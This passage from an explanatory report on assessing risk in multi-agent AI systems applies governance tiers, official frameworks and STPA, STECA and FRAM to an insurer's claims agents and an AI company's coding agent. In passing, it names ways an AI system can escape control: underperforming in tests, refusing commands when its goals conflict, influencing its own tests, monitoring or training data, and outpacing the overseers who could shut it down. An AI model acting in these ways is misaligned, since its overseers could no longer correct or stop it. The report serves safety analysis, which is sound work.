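The agencies also warn that tools may act outside the part of the system the operator monitors, so the inventory should show where the logs stop. If the payment agent's log ends when it sends an instruction to the bank, the insurer cannot tell from that log whether the money arrived.

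For a computer-use agent, it is more useful to record which accounts the computer is logged in to than to list tools. The agent has one tool, the computer, and IMDA notes that it can do anything a person could do with the same computer and browser. Any inventory also goes out of date when agents load new packages or start further agents while they run. The Five Eyes agencies therefore advise operators to compare their register of agents periodically with the agents actually running, and to refuse access to any agent not on the register.

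### Who can act on a hazard

After finding a hazard, an assessor still has to find someone who can remove it. Reid and colleagues distinguish three governance tiers by the least common authority that binds the interacting agents. Two agents in the same firm may answer to one authority while one of them also deals with an agent outside the firm, so the assessor should assign each link between agents to a tier before assigning the whole system to one.

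In the first tier, one organisation governs every agent and has authority over every control. The risks arise from interactions among its own agents, for instance when one accepts another's error as fact. An organisation that buys a model or an agent from a vendor stays in this tier, because Reid and colleagues treat the two firms as jointly deploying one agent.

In the second tier, several organisations connect their agents under a shared framework, which they agree among themselves or accept from a platform. Reid and colleagues compare this to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which is routine because both countries follow the same international rules. The organisations may want different things, and none of them can inspect the others' agents. They may also use the same word differently, so a field marked "authorised" means one thing to the sender and another to the receiver.

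If the insurer joined a platform on which repair shops' agents submit invoices, it could still limit what its own agents accept. But only the platform, or the participants by joint agreement, could define each field, issue identities to all the agents, monitor them as a group or require participants to disclose which model they use. Disclosure is important because firms that buy from the same few providers may have agents that miss the same problems.

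The third tier is the open environment, where agents interact on public infrastructure and no single authority governs all of them. The new risks come from agents whose identity or behaviour nobody can verify, and from what large numbers of agents do together. A deployer can treat every other agent as untrusted, and contain and check each interaction. Further protection depends on voluntary standards and public infrastructure, which no deployer can create alone.

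Reid and colleagues also follow four governance practices across the tiers. Attribution establishes which agent, and which person or organisation behind it, caused an outcome. Authorisation ensures that an agent acts with a mandate. Oversight lets people see what agents are doing and intervene, and evaluation establishes whether the system is fit for its purpose. The deployer's position in each changes roughly as follows:

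| Practice | One organisation | Shared framework | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Can log every step and give every agent a named owner | Holds only its own logs unless the parties share records | May find no identifiable owner behind the other agent |
| Authorisation | Can set each permission and check it again at every step | Can restrict its own agents, but cannot reverse a completed payment or data transfer alone | Has to verify every request, because nobody vouches for the sender |
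| Oversight | Can see all activity, though possibly too much of it to review | Needs shared monitoring to see how all the agents behave together | Sees only its own side |
| Evaluation | Can test the assembled system | Needs the other parties' cooperation to test it | Can test its own agents against simulated strangers |

The evidence is weaker for the second tier than for the first. Several of Reid and colleagues' examples have people on one side. The company Pactum, for example, provides agents that negotiate with Walmart's human suppliers. Some of the expected failures are therefore extrapolated from systems in which only one party is automated.

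The insurer's three agents belong in the first tier, and Reid and colleagues use an internal claims pipeline as an example of that tier. But they place Nemo, a real claims agent that Allianz runs, in the second. They warn that an organisation can misjudge its tier if it assumes that its customers are people, because a customer may use an agent to fill in the form. The link to a customer belongs in the second tier if the organisation can trust the customer to follow its terms of use, and in the third if it can't.

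Every insurer expects some fraud, so once claimants can submit claims through their own agents, the link between claimant and intake agent belongs in the open tier. The links among the insurer's own agents stay in the first tier. The insurer can still change its instructions, limits and staffing, but it can't inspect a claimant's agent or find out which model produced a document.

The first tier may not be secure inside the firm either. Reid and colleagues count any unit with its own governing authority as an "organisation", including a division or a team. If the finance department ran the payment agent and the claims department ran the other two, someone would have to decide in advance which department could stop payments when the case files looked wrong.

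### What the official frameworks ask an assessor to record

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) sets out the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework of GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency. The framework covers the components of each agent and the design that connects them, but it is distinctive in starting from a list of capabilities, meaning actions that the system can take on its own. The illustrative insurer would declare "business transactions" for the payment agent and "file and data management" for all three agents.

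Khoo and colleagues prefer capabilities to tools because many tools do the same job and one tool can do many. Several products search the web, while a single connection to the code-hosting service GitHub lets an agent read proposed changes and commit new code. Separate rules for every tool would soon be out of date. Capabilities are also easier for people without technical training to understand.

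The assessor uses a central register to look up the risks attached to each capability, component and design element, then scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood. A risk needs explicit controls if it reaches the organisation's threshold on both scales. Khoo and colleagues apply this method to a hypothetical research agent with three capabilities. They begin with 38 risks, set the thresholds at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and end with 10 risks and 17 controls.

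The thresholds make the work manageable, but they also leave out rare disasters. Under those settings, a risk with the maximum impact of 5 and a likelihood of 3 would need no explicit control. The insurer's month of storms could well be left out this way. An organisation could avoid this by keeping every risk with the highest impact score, however unlikely it seems.

The approach is also weak on interactions. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that risks can arise from a combination of capabilities and can remain after the organisation applies its controls. But they suggest keeping only risks that research or industry cases support, which would leave out a hazard specific to one firm's process. The insurer could declare every capability correctly and still miss that the assessment agent treats a claimant's own estimate as a verified amount.

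IMDA asks the assessor to consider the impact and likelihood of risks in the use case. Impact depends on how much error the domain can tolerate, whether the agent handles sensitive data or can reach outside systems, whether it can change things or only read them, and how easily someone could reverse its actions. Likelihood depends on the agent's autonomy, the complexity of the task and of the system, exposure to outside systems, and whether another company supplies the agent. IMDA also wants a central catalogue that lists agents, their permissions, and a unique identity for each agent linked to a supervising agent, a person or a department. People who delegate authority to an agent should record the delegation and should not give the agent more authority than they have.

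Another of IMDA's case studies shows how the software company Dayos acted on such an assessment. Dayos scored each type of internal IT request by how bad an error would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent now handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer has to approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence costs but does not report how often the agent was wrong, so the case does not show whether the method made the work safer.

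The Five Eyes agencies concentrate on security and are the most specific about permissions. They sort risks into five classes: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. In addition to the register of agents, they want a register of third-party components and a list of approved tools and their versions. Khoo and colleagues avoid this level of detail. A central team that has to sort hundreds of systems can work with capabilities, but an engineer who has to block a compromised tool needs to know the exact version.

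| Framework | What the assessor starts from | What goes on record |
|---|---|---|
| Reid and colleagues | Links between agents | The tier, the applicable failure modes and who can apply each control |
| Khoo and colleagues | Capabilities of the system | Declared capabilities, scored risks and chosen controls, which a central team checks |
| IMDA | The use case | Impact and likelihood factors, agents' identities and permissions, delegations and the risk that remains |
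| Australian Cyber Security Centre and partners | Security threats and privileges | Agents and their roles, outside components, tool versions, delegations with expiry dates and the owner of each risk |

The insurer could use Reid and colleagues' tiers to decide whom to approach about a hazard, and it could draw on the Five Eyes registers for its inventory. It would still need its own list of losses to judge which entries matter.

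The two sets of official guidance could lead the insurer to different decisions about deployment. The Five Eyes agencies say that organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The claims pipeline reads medical records and sends money that may be hard to recover, so an insurer following this advice would probably not run it in its present form. IMDA leaves the organisation to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and one arrangement it describes requires human approval only for critical steps, such as payments above a set amount. IMDA's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes. The insurer could keep its $2,000 limit under IMDA's approach, but would have to justify letting the agents pay up to 7,000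 smaller claims a month that no person has checked.

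## Finding unsafe actions with a control model

The insurer has to know how its agents' payments could go wrong, and whether anyone could stop them in time, to justify letting the agents pay up to 7,000 claims a month unchecked. It can investigate both questions with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). An analyst models the system as controllers that give commands, then looks for situations where giving a command, or failing to give it, would create a hazard. The steps below follow the handbook by Leveson and Thomas (2018), who developed the method and take many of their examples from aviation.

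### Accidents as a problem of control

STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in which an accident happens when a system does not keep its own behaviour within safe limits. This can happen because a part breaks or because working parts interact in unplanned ways. Older methods mostly treat an accident as a chain of failures, so engineers using them try to make parts more reliable or to put barriers between one failure and the next.

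The Mars Polar Lander is one of Leveson and Thomas's examples. The lander used engines to slow its descent, and its software had to switch them off at touchdown. Sensors in the legs signalled touchdown, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. This was expected, but the software's requirements did not mention it. The software treated a false signal as a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the ground.

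The software here is the controller, the part of a system that makes decisions and gives commands. The controlled process is whatever the commands act on, in this case the descent. Feedback is the information the controller receives about that process, such as the signals from the legs. The controller uses feedback to maintain a process model, its picture of the process's state, which in the lander's case was wrong. A human controller's process model is what the person believes about the situation.

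Missing feedback can also cause damage. Pilots at the University of Graz kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals lasted in real aircraft. The simulator did not reproduce the slight dip of the nose as an aircraft comes to a stop, so the pilots braked harder and longer than necessary. Correcting the software was a better remedy than buying stronger pedals.

### Losses and hazards

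The analyst begins with the losses, which the insurer has already listed, and then names the hazards that lead to them. Leveson and Thomas advise that each hazard describe the whole system and leave out causes. "The payment agent crashes" is a cause, and an analyst who started from it could easily overlook other reasons a claim might go unpaid. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, because the hazard should define what unsafe means. A list of more than about seven to ten hazards is usually too detailed.

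For the illustrative insurer, three will do:

| Hazard | Worst-case condition | Resulting loss | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pipeline issues payment instructions that do not match what the insurer owes | The recipient spends the money, or an underpaid claimant does not notice | A wrong payment, or a claimant who receives too little | Every instruction must match an amount that the insurer owes and has not yet paid |
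| The pipeline holds more valid claims than it can settle by their due dates | The claimants cannot afford repairs in the meantime | Claimants wait too long | The pipeline must settle every valid claim by its due date |
| Claimants' details are open to people who do not need them | Somebody copies them | A breach of privacy | Only people and agents working on a claim may read its details |

Each preventive constraint states that a hazard must not occur. The insurer also needs constraints for when prevention fails. If the pipeline issues wrong instructions, someone has to detect them and stop more money from leaving. Carlucci and colleagues add constraints on recovery, which here would mean reclaiming the money and correcting the case files. At this stage a constraint should not name a particular solution, because the analyst might then overlook a better one.

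### The control structure

The analyst now draws a diagram of the controllers and what they control. Authority runs down the page, so downward arrows are commands and upward arrows are feedback. Suppose that a monitoring program totals the insurer's payments and reports to an operations manager every 30 minutes, and that the manager can stop the payment agent. The same information fits in a table:

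| Controller | Commands | Feedback | What its process model has to get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations manager | Set the review limit; stop or restart the payment agent | The monitor's report | Whether the insurer owes the money that is going out |
| Human reviewers | Approve, change or reject large and flagged claims | Case file and claimant's documents | Whether evidence supports the amount |
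| Assessment agent | Set the amount; flag doubtful claims | Case file and policy records | Whether anyone has verified the figure in the file |
| Payment agent | Instruct the bank to pay | The bank's reply; payment status in the case file | Which claims the insurer has already paid |

To fill in such a table, Leveson and Thomas start from each controller's responsibilities. They work out what commands it needs, what information it needs to choose among them, and what feedback would supply that information. This can expose problems before the main analysis begins. The payment agent needs to have information about which claims the insurer has paid, but it depends on the bank's reply to get it. The manager can stop payments but receives only a half-hourly total.

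The table leaves out the intake agent because that agent mainly supplies information. It can also flag a claim, so another analyst might call it a controller. Leveson and Thomas say such choices usually make little difference to the results. The analysis would identify a late flag either as a late command in the next step or as late feedback in the step after that.

A control structure records who can give commands to whom. It carries no assumption that anyone obeys them.

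### Unsafe control actions

There are four ways in which a command can create a hazard:

- The controller does not give it when the situation requires it.
- The controller gives it when it should not.
- The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

Only a command with a duration can go wrong in the fourth way. A payment instruction is a single event, but a stop command puts the payment agent on hold until the manager lifts it. The analyst goes through every command in this manner:

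| | Payment agent: "pay this claim" | Operations manager: "stop payments" |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | An approved claim reaches its due date and the agent sends nothing | The agent is sending duplicates and the manager does not stop it |
| Given | The insurer has already paid the claim | The agent has marked a claim as paid but has not yet sent the money |
| Wrong time or order | The agent pays a $6,000 claim before a reviewer has approved it | The manager stops the agent after the duplicates have left the account |
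| Wrong duration | Does not apply | The manager lifts the hold before engineers have repaired the fault, or keeps it long afterwards |

Every entry has to state the circumstances that make the command unsafe, because no useful command is unsafe in all circumstances. The pipeline is meant to make payments such as $1,500 for a claim, but the payment is unsafe if the insurer has already paid that claim. The entry should also describe the actual circumstances, whatever the agent has recorded. "The agent pays a claim because it has wrongly recorded the first payment as failed" combines the unsafe action with one of its causes. An analyst who wrote that might never consider other causes, such as two copies of the agent working through the same list.

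Leveson and Thomas say that the four categories are provably complete, provided that the second includes commands of the wrong size or direction, such as a payment that is too large. However, an analyst can still miss unsafe actions within a category. An analyst who never thinks of a claim that the insurer has already paid will leave it out, and the omission won't be visible in the table.

They also tell analysts to list an unsafe command even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work under the worst conditions. The assessor of the claims pipeline should therefore record the duplicate payment even if the bank usually rejects duplicates.

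### Loss scenarios

In the last step, the analyst works backwards from each unsafe control action to explain how it could happen. The controller might break down, its rules for choosing commands might be flawed, it might receive a bad command from another controller, or its process model might be wrong. The analyst also has to consider good commands that have no effect because they are lost in transmission or the controlled process does not respond.

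Suppose the bank accepts a batch of payments but its confirmations arrive late. The payment agent's harness treats an unconfirmed payment as failed and sends it again. It gives each attempt a new reference number, so the bank handles it as a new payment. Every claim in the batch is worth $2,000 or less and none is flagged, so no reviewer sees them. The harness keeps going through the list, sending 20 payments a minute.

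The monitor's report may arrive too late for the manager to stop this. If the monitor counts only confirmed payments, the duplicates won't appear in the report. Even a timely command could fail, because the manager might stop one copy of the payment agent while another keeps running. Carlucci and colleagues list general versions of these problems, including feedback that measures the wrong thing and commands that reach the wrong copy of an agent.

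Leveson and Thomas say that the most common mistake at this stage is to list single factors, such as "late confirmation", instead of writing out the whole scenario. A late confirmation does little harm unless it combines with the retry rule, the new reference numbers and the half-hourly report.

### How quickly the insurer has to respond

In the worst case, the retry loop starts just after the monitor has reported. By the next report, 30 minutes later, the payment agent has sent 20 × 30 = 600 payments of up to $2,000 each, for a total of up to $1.2 million. This assumes that the manager stops the agent as soon as the report arrives. If reading the report and stopping the agent takes ten minutes, the total rises to 800 payments and up to $1.6 million.

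The constraint on the manager follows from the unsafe control action: the manager must stop the payment agent before the duplicates cost more than the insurer is prepared to lose. An engineer cannot test this without a number. If L is the largest loss the insurer will accept, r the number of payments per minute and v the largest payment that can go out without review, then the time T from the first duplicate until payments cease must satisfy

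T ≤ L / (r × v).

T is the time it takes to detect the fault, decide to act and carry out the stop. If the insurer will accept a loss of $80,000, T can be at most 80,000 / (20 × 2,000) = 2 minutes. A manager who gets a report every 30 minutes could not meet that limit. Leveson and Thomas include such limits in their constraints from the start. In their main example, an aircraft's automatic brakes must engage within a set number of seconds after touchdown, and the number is left blank until engineers can supply it.

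For r, the insurer should use the fastest rate at which the agent could send payments, since another fault might produce a faster loop. If the agent could send 200 a minute, the manager would have 12 seconds. The insurer can't rely on a person to notice a fault and act that quickly, so it would have to automate the stop or slow the payments down.

Slowing payments down may be easier than it sounds. With a response time of 40 minutes, a loss limit of $80,000 allows one payment a minute. The insurer usually handles 10,000 claims a month, or about one every four minutes if the payment agent works around the clock. If the agent worked only during office hours, the usual claims would take up nearly the whole allowance, and valid claims would pile up in a month of storms. The assessor can spot this trade-off between limiting losses and settling claims on time because late settlement is also on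 the list of hazards.

### A stop command for a coding agent

The control structure that Carlucci and colleagues draw for the coding agent in their generic AI company has three controllers. A safety and security team can shut down a running copy of the agent or replace its output with that of a trusted model. A software engineer can also shut it down, and can instruct it by chat or change its permissions. The agent is a controller too, because it writes code and runs commands that change the company's codebase, which is the controlled process. They identify eight hazards:

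- The agent has more permissions than its task requires.
- The company adopts the agent's output without effective independent checks.
- Only automated components filter critical monitoring data before it reaches a person.
- The safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy.
- The company gives the agent a problem beyond the range of work for which it has validated the agent.
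- The agent acts faster than the people and programs overseeing it can detect a problem and intervene.
- The agent influences the tests, monitoring tools or training data that the company uses to judge it.
- The company has come to depend on the agent in ways that prevent a safe shutdown or a return to an earlier state.

The paper derives 22 unsafe control actions from seven commands. The one it discusses most is a shutdown command that the safety team gives only after the agent has produced harmful output. This can happen, and do harm, without any component breaking. The team may have recognised the danger but had to wait for the company's approval procedure, or the warning may have sat in a queue or got lost among routine alerts. Automated systems may also have picked up the harmful code before the shutdown, so stopping the agent would no longer stop the harm.

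The half-hour delay in the insurance example is realistic for an AI company. Carlucci and colleagues cite an account in which OpenAI reports a 30-minute delay in reviewing the activity of its internal coding agents. How much the delay matters depends on what an agent can do in half an hour, and the delay alone does not show that any harm occurred.

Their timing constraint can't be applied as written. It requires the delay in detection and intervention to be shorter than the agent's "operational velocity", which compares a length of time with a speed. A company would have to convert it into a limit on harm before intervention, as the insurer does with its $80,000. The fallback is more practical. If the agent outpaces its overseers, the company has to slow it down or hold back its output until they catch up.

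Their cross-references also have a gap. They link the late shutdown command to several hazards, but not to the hazard of the agent outpacing its overseers, which describes the same problem. A company that checked only the commands linked to that hazard would miss the late shutdown command. Such slips are easy to make in a large table, which is a good reason to have a second analyst check the links.

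The Hugging Face incident is a real case of a missing stop command, since OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June. In STPA's terms, the process model of the incident response leaders left out the agents' message board. However, events are easy to fit into these categories afterwards, and this does not prove that an STPA in May would have predicted them.

### Prompts for systems that contain AI

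STPA predates language-model agents, and its general questions about controllers and feedback can give an analyst too few ideas about AI. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tried the method on three cases, none involving a language-model agent: a linear model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, an insulin-dosing system based on reinforcement learning, and image generators used for storyboards. They found that the steps still applied but needed adapting to systems that are opaque, act autonomously or produce complex output.

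*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) includes a table of prompts for the last step. Each prompt links a feature of AI to a way control can fail. For example, if an AI system acts much faster than the person in charge, the person cannot react to feedback and has to predict what the system will do, which may be difficult. The insurer would then have to decide in advance when payments should stop.

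Other prompts concern the controller's willingness to act. A manager may know that the payment agent should stop but hesitate because thousands of claimants are waiting and the staff can no longer pay them by hand. An organisation that has merely been lucky may relax a safeguard because nothing has gone wrong. A controller with a flawed process model may also overestimate what an AI system can do, or underestimate it because the system performed below its real ability in tests.

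Some of the prompts are about an AI system that does not carry out a command. The system's goals may conflict with the command, but Barrett and colleagues also include a system that understands the situation better than its controller and refuses because obeying would create a hazard. An analyst who treats every refusal as a fault would miss cases where the command itself is unsafe.

The prompts cover only cases where a person controls a process that includes AI while it is running. Barrett and colleagues leave out automated controllers, people who try to subvert control, and interactions among several agents. The insurer could use the prompts to examine how the manager controls the payment agent, but they offer little help with an error that passes from the intake agent to the assessment agent. The only worked example is a hypothetical agent that an intelligence agency uses to look for bomb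 threats in chats. The same team wrote and applied the prompts, so it is not yet clear how much they would help anyone else.

### Fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP

Carlucci and colleagues considered several older methods before choosing STPA and two others, STECA and FRAM, which deal with missing responsibilities and gradual drift. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from an unwanted event and works down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists how each component could fail and what would follow. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a process point by point and considers departures from the intended design, such as too much or too little flow.

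They set fault trees aside because the method traces harm to failed parts and assumes a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. FMEA examines one component at a time, so it is less suited to hazards that arise between components. HAZOP assumes well-defined steps with a clear purpose and does not allow for an adversary. Leveson and Thomas object more generally that the older methods study components separately and combine the results, which works only if each component behaves the same alone as it does in the whole system.

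The retry loop example supports the objection to FMEA. An FMEA of the payment agent would probably include "sends the same payment twice", but an FMEA of the monitor would be less likely to include the half-hourly report, because the monitor is working as specified. A fault tree could combine the loop with the slow report, but only if the analyst counted a correctly working monitor as a cause.

The case against HAZOP is weaker. A team that considered "more payments than intended" and "report arrives late" could find both halves of the problem. The claims pipeline also has the well-defined steps that HAZOP requires, which a coding agent with a broad remit may lack. STPA has no special treatment of adversaries either. To cover security, Leveson and Thomas have the analyst consider how an attacker could cause each scenario, and a HAZOP team could do the same.

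Direct evidence is harder to weigh. Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that the older methods found, plus many more, at much lower cost. But they developed the method, and their handbook refers readers to workshop presentations instead of setting out the comparisons. Carlucci and colleagues did not run the older methods on their coding agent, and Barrett and colleagues say they made no comparison with other approaches. STPA is a sensible first choice for the insurer because the insurer's worst hazards involve timing and misunderstanding between parts that work. FMEA would still be reasonable for equipment that does break, as would a fault tree once the insurer knows which combinations of events it wants to calculate probabilities for.

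### What an STPA does not settle

Analysts can disagree about the control structure and the scenarios, as well as about losses and boundaries, and these disagreements may be more common with AI systems. Rismani and colleagues point out that everyone agrees a crashing aircraft is unsafe, while people dispute which effects of an AI system count as harm. The insurer could have two people draw the control structure separately and then discuss the differences.

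The lists also grow quickly. With only three controllers, Carlucci and colleagues arrived at about 250 loss scenarios, which they found too detailed to work with and grouped into 35 general types. An insurer that did the same would have to decide which to deal with first, and STPA offers limited help with that. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they lead to. This works when some hazards threaten lives and others only delay a flight. It would not have separated the coding agent's eight hazards, since all of them can damage the company's reputation and seven can lead to a loss of human control.

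Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank their findings, arguing that estimates of severity and likelihood made without operating data would give a false impression of precision. Leveson and Thomas are also wary of early estimates, because they have seen real projects dismiss hazards as very unlikely even though the causal scenarios were reasonable. Both points are fair, but a company with a limited budget will rank the hazards anyway, if only by choosing which to repair first. The insurer can base part of its ranking on its records of how often the bank's confirmations arrive late.

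A scenario on paper is also still a hypothesis about the real system. The retry scenario assumes that the harness gives each attempt a new reference number. If the harness reuses the old one and the bank rejects repeats, retries cannot cause the $1.2 million loss. An engineer could check this by delaying confirmations in a test copy of the pipeline and counting the payments sent.

### Language models as drafting aids

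Much of STPA is going through categories and listing possibilities, which a language model can do quickly. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to draft an analysis of a web application that recommends hiking trails. They consider STPA too laborious for most software teams and hope models will make it practical. Starting from 20 groups of stakeholders and 145 losses, they obtained 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than $2. They then had the model merge similar hazards under human supervision, leaving 50.

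They say they would not otherwise have anticipated some of those hazards, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas. But 50 is several times the number that Leveson and Thomas consider manageable, and some entries break the handbook's rules. One hazard is the lack of a central dashboard, which is a missing solution rather than a dangerous state. One unsafe control action is that delays can cause poor performance and frustrate users. It describes a result but not when a delay would be unsafe, so nobody could derive a constraint from it.

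Hong and colleagues deliberately used a looser version of STPA, and newer models than GPT-4o may make fewer such mistakes. A more lasting problem is that people tend to work from the list in front of them. Carlucci and colleagues had one model draft their loss scenarios and another group them. They warn that this can skew which scenarios an analyst considers and does not guarantee full coverage. The insurer's analyst could reduce that risk by writing a first list of unsafe control actions before consulting a model. Someone who knows the pipeline would still have to check every draft, because a model given only a description of the pipeline cannot determine how the bank treats a repeated reference number.

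## Finding gaps in responsibility and gradual drift

An STPA starts from commands that somebody already has the authority to give. If the illustrative insurer has never decided who keeps the agents' rules for flagging claims up to date, the analyst may leave that job out of the control structure, and then the list of unsafe commands will omit it too. STPA is also less suited to finding safeguards that weaken over months, though it can find some. For example, one of the 35 general loss scenarios in Carlucci and colleagues is a controller that has seen so many harmless warnings that it no longer responds to real ones.

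They used two further methods to look for these problems directly. Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) finds responsibilities that nobody has assigned. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) examines how ordinary variation in different parts of the work can combine.

### Reading a plan for missing owners

Early in a project, engineers often have only a concept of operations, a plain-language description of who will do what in the finished system. STPA needs more detail, but by one defence estimate, engineers make 70–80% of the decisions that affect safety at this early stage. Fleming and Leveson (2015) therefore introduced STECA to fill the gap, in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*.

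The analyst reads the document passage by passage and asks what each one describes: a controller, a controlled process, a sensor that supplies feedback, or an actuator that carries out a command. Together the answers form a control structure, which the analyst checks in three ways:

- Somebody must be responsible for preventing each hazard, and none of their other goals may conflict with that.
- Each controller must have a suitable goal, a way to act on the process and feedback about it.
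- If several controllers can command the same process, they need a consistent picture of it and a rule about whose command takes priority.

Fleming and Leveson applied these checks to a plan for American air traffic control in which aircraft follow computed paths. Controllers had to keep aircraft apart and keep each one on its agreed path. These goals conflict if another aircraft is in the way, so they required that separation come first. The third check showed that an aircraft could receive paths from both air traffic control and its airline. One remedy was to take the airline out of the negotiation shortly before departure.

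An earlier hazard analysis of the same plan listed "human error" as a cause, which gives a designer very little information. Fleming and Leveson report that STECA finds many more types of scenario than such analyses, although they are evaluating their own method.

### What AI companies' public documents leave open

AI companies do not publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for a generic company from published safety frameworks, risk reports, descriptions of models and existing law. They followed the fuller version of STECA in Fleming (2015), *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development*, and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents describe monitoring and enforcement in some detail, and most of the findings in those areas concern whether a control is fast or extensive enough. Much less is public about who makes and maintains the rules.

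Four actions have no named person or team to carry them out:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources a model can reach;
- assessing catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, and summarising it every quarter;
- pausing or restricting a model, or passing its work to a weaker but trusted one;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator.

Risk assessments and summaries have no assigned owner. Carlucci and colleagues consider this gap especially important because California law requires both and outsiders should be able to verify them. According to their own table, the same law also requires the incident reports.

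A second group of gaps involves enforcement rules that have no owner. The documents describe access controls, lists of permitted commands, sandboxes and automated tests of security properties, but do not identify who writes the policy each one enforces. Code reviewers examine changes one at a time, so a series of acceptable changes could produce a weak policy that nobody approved as a whole.

According to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), something similar happened at Boeing. The 737 MAX's MCAS software, which could push the aircraft's nose down, began as a minor system for rare conditions. During development, Boeing expanded the software's authority and made it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Faulty sensor data then led to two fatal crashes.

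The third pattern is that a named safety officer can authorise temporary deployment before a full audit, but no named person can pause or reroute a model already in use. The broader claim that nobody has a matching power to reduce deployment is weaker, because elsewhere in the same analysis the officer can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment.

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have controls that its public documents omit, including an owner for every one of these actions. They therefore propose a second pass that compares each requirement with outside evidence, such as research and whistleblowers' accounts, and labels it evidenced, violated or unknown. An "unknown" is a reason to ask the company for disclosure. Because the generic company combines material from several real ones, the findings also cannot show which company has which gap. A control that only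 one company describes could count as present for all of them.

The insurer in the example can settle such questions by asking its own staff. Its operations manager can change how much work reaches the reviewers, but the half-hourly report covers only payments, not the number of claims waiting. Suppose the agents must also flag "doubtful" claims, but their instructions don't specify who decides what counts as doubtful. The insurer could fix both gaps before any claim goes wrong.

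### How safeguards drift

Drift is the gradual weakening of safeguards through ordinary adjustments that are each reasonable on their own. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) gives an influential account of why it happens. Managers push for efficiency, and workers look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move daily practice towards the limit of what is safe. Someone who goes a little too far may see no effect, because other safeguards still hold, and may not know that colleagues elsewhere are relying in the same way on the safeguard that person has weakened.

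Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge. Added equipment, overloaded lorries and too many passengers had made the ship less stable. Separately, a transfer to a different route and time pressure had changed how the crew docked and worked. Different departments made these decisions, each trying to save money or time, and none could easily see the combined effect.

Barkett and colleagues help explain why people inside an organisation may not stop the drift. Engineers had seen erosion in the seals of the space shuttle's booster rockets on flights before Challenger broke apart in 1986. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable. Engineers previously had to show that a launch was safe, but by the night before the disaster, those who wanted a delay had to show that it was unsafe.

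They argue by analogy that AI companies face the same pressures, and more intensely, but they do not measure drift at any of them. They chose well-documented disasters, which can show how drift works but, as they concede, not how often it ends in failure.

An organisation also cannot simply forbid adjustments. Rasmussen notes that people practically never follow instructions exactly, and that civil servants who want to strike can do so by strictly following the rules. Removing a monitoring rule that has never caught anything may be sensible, but the danger is that nobody considers the combined effect of all the adjustments.

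### Modelling everyday work with FRAM

FRAM starts with how work normally succeeds. In *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, Hollnagel (2018) argues that success and failure arise in much the same way. Instructions never cover everything, so people adjust to the time, tools and information they have. These adjustments are approximate but usually good enough. However, several can coincide and produce a disproportionately large effect. Hollnagel calls this functional resonance, by analogy with small pushes that make a swing go high.

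The analyst divides the work into functions, which are activities needed to reach a goal, and describes each by up to six aspects. For the insurer's function "to review a claim", they might be:

| Aspect | Meaning | Illustrative example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What the function works on, or what starts it | A claim above $2,000 or with a flag |
| Output | The result | An approved, changed or rejected amount |
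| Precondition | What has to be true before it starts | The claimant's documents are in the case file |
| Resource | What it uses while it runs | Reviewers' working hours |
| Control | What guides or regulates it | The review guidelines |
| Time | When it must happen, or for how long | The claim's due date |

Two functions are coupled when the Output of one supplies an aspect of the other, such as its Input or a Resource. Hollnagel requires the analyst to identify where every aspect comes from, including sources that people take for granted. Reviewers' hours, for example, come from a function such as "to staff the review team". If nothing connects that function to the number of claims, the team will not grow as the workload increases.

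Next, the analyst considers how each Output can vary in timing (early, on time, late or missing) and in precision (precise, acceptable or imprecise). An acceptable Output is usable, but whoever receives it has to adjust. The analyst then traces the couplings to find where several variations could combine, and recommends ways to monitor or dampen them.

To keep the model manageable, the analyst treats some functions as background, meaning they stay constant during the activity. Treating a policy this way is reasonable for a single claim, but it would hide drift in a year-long study. Hollnagel allows the analyst to move a function into the foreground, and Carlucci and colleagues did so with the function that sets policies and permissions.

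Carlucci and colleagues also departed from FRAM's default assumption that machines vary little while people vary quickly and widely. A coding agent's work can vary as much as a person's, at machine speed and without the social accountability that restrains people. Hollnagel permits such exceptions, but Carlucci and colleagues suggest that the method may need a formal category for AI agents.

### Four ways a sound design can weaken

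Their model has four foreground functions: a developer assigns work to the agent, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated checks decide whether to accept it, and a monitoring team examines the agent's activity. They asked what would happen if several functions at once produced work that was merely acceptable, and described four patterns.

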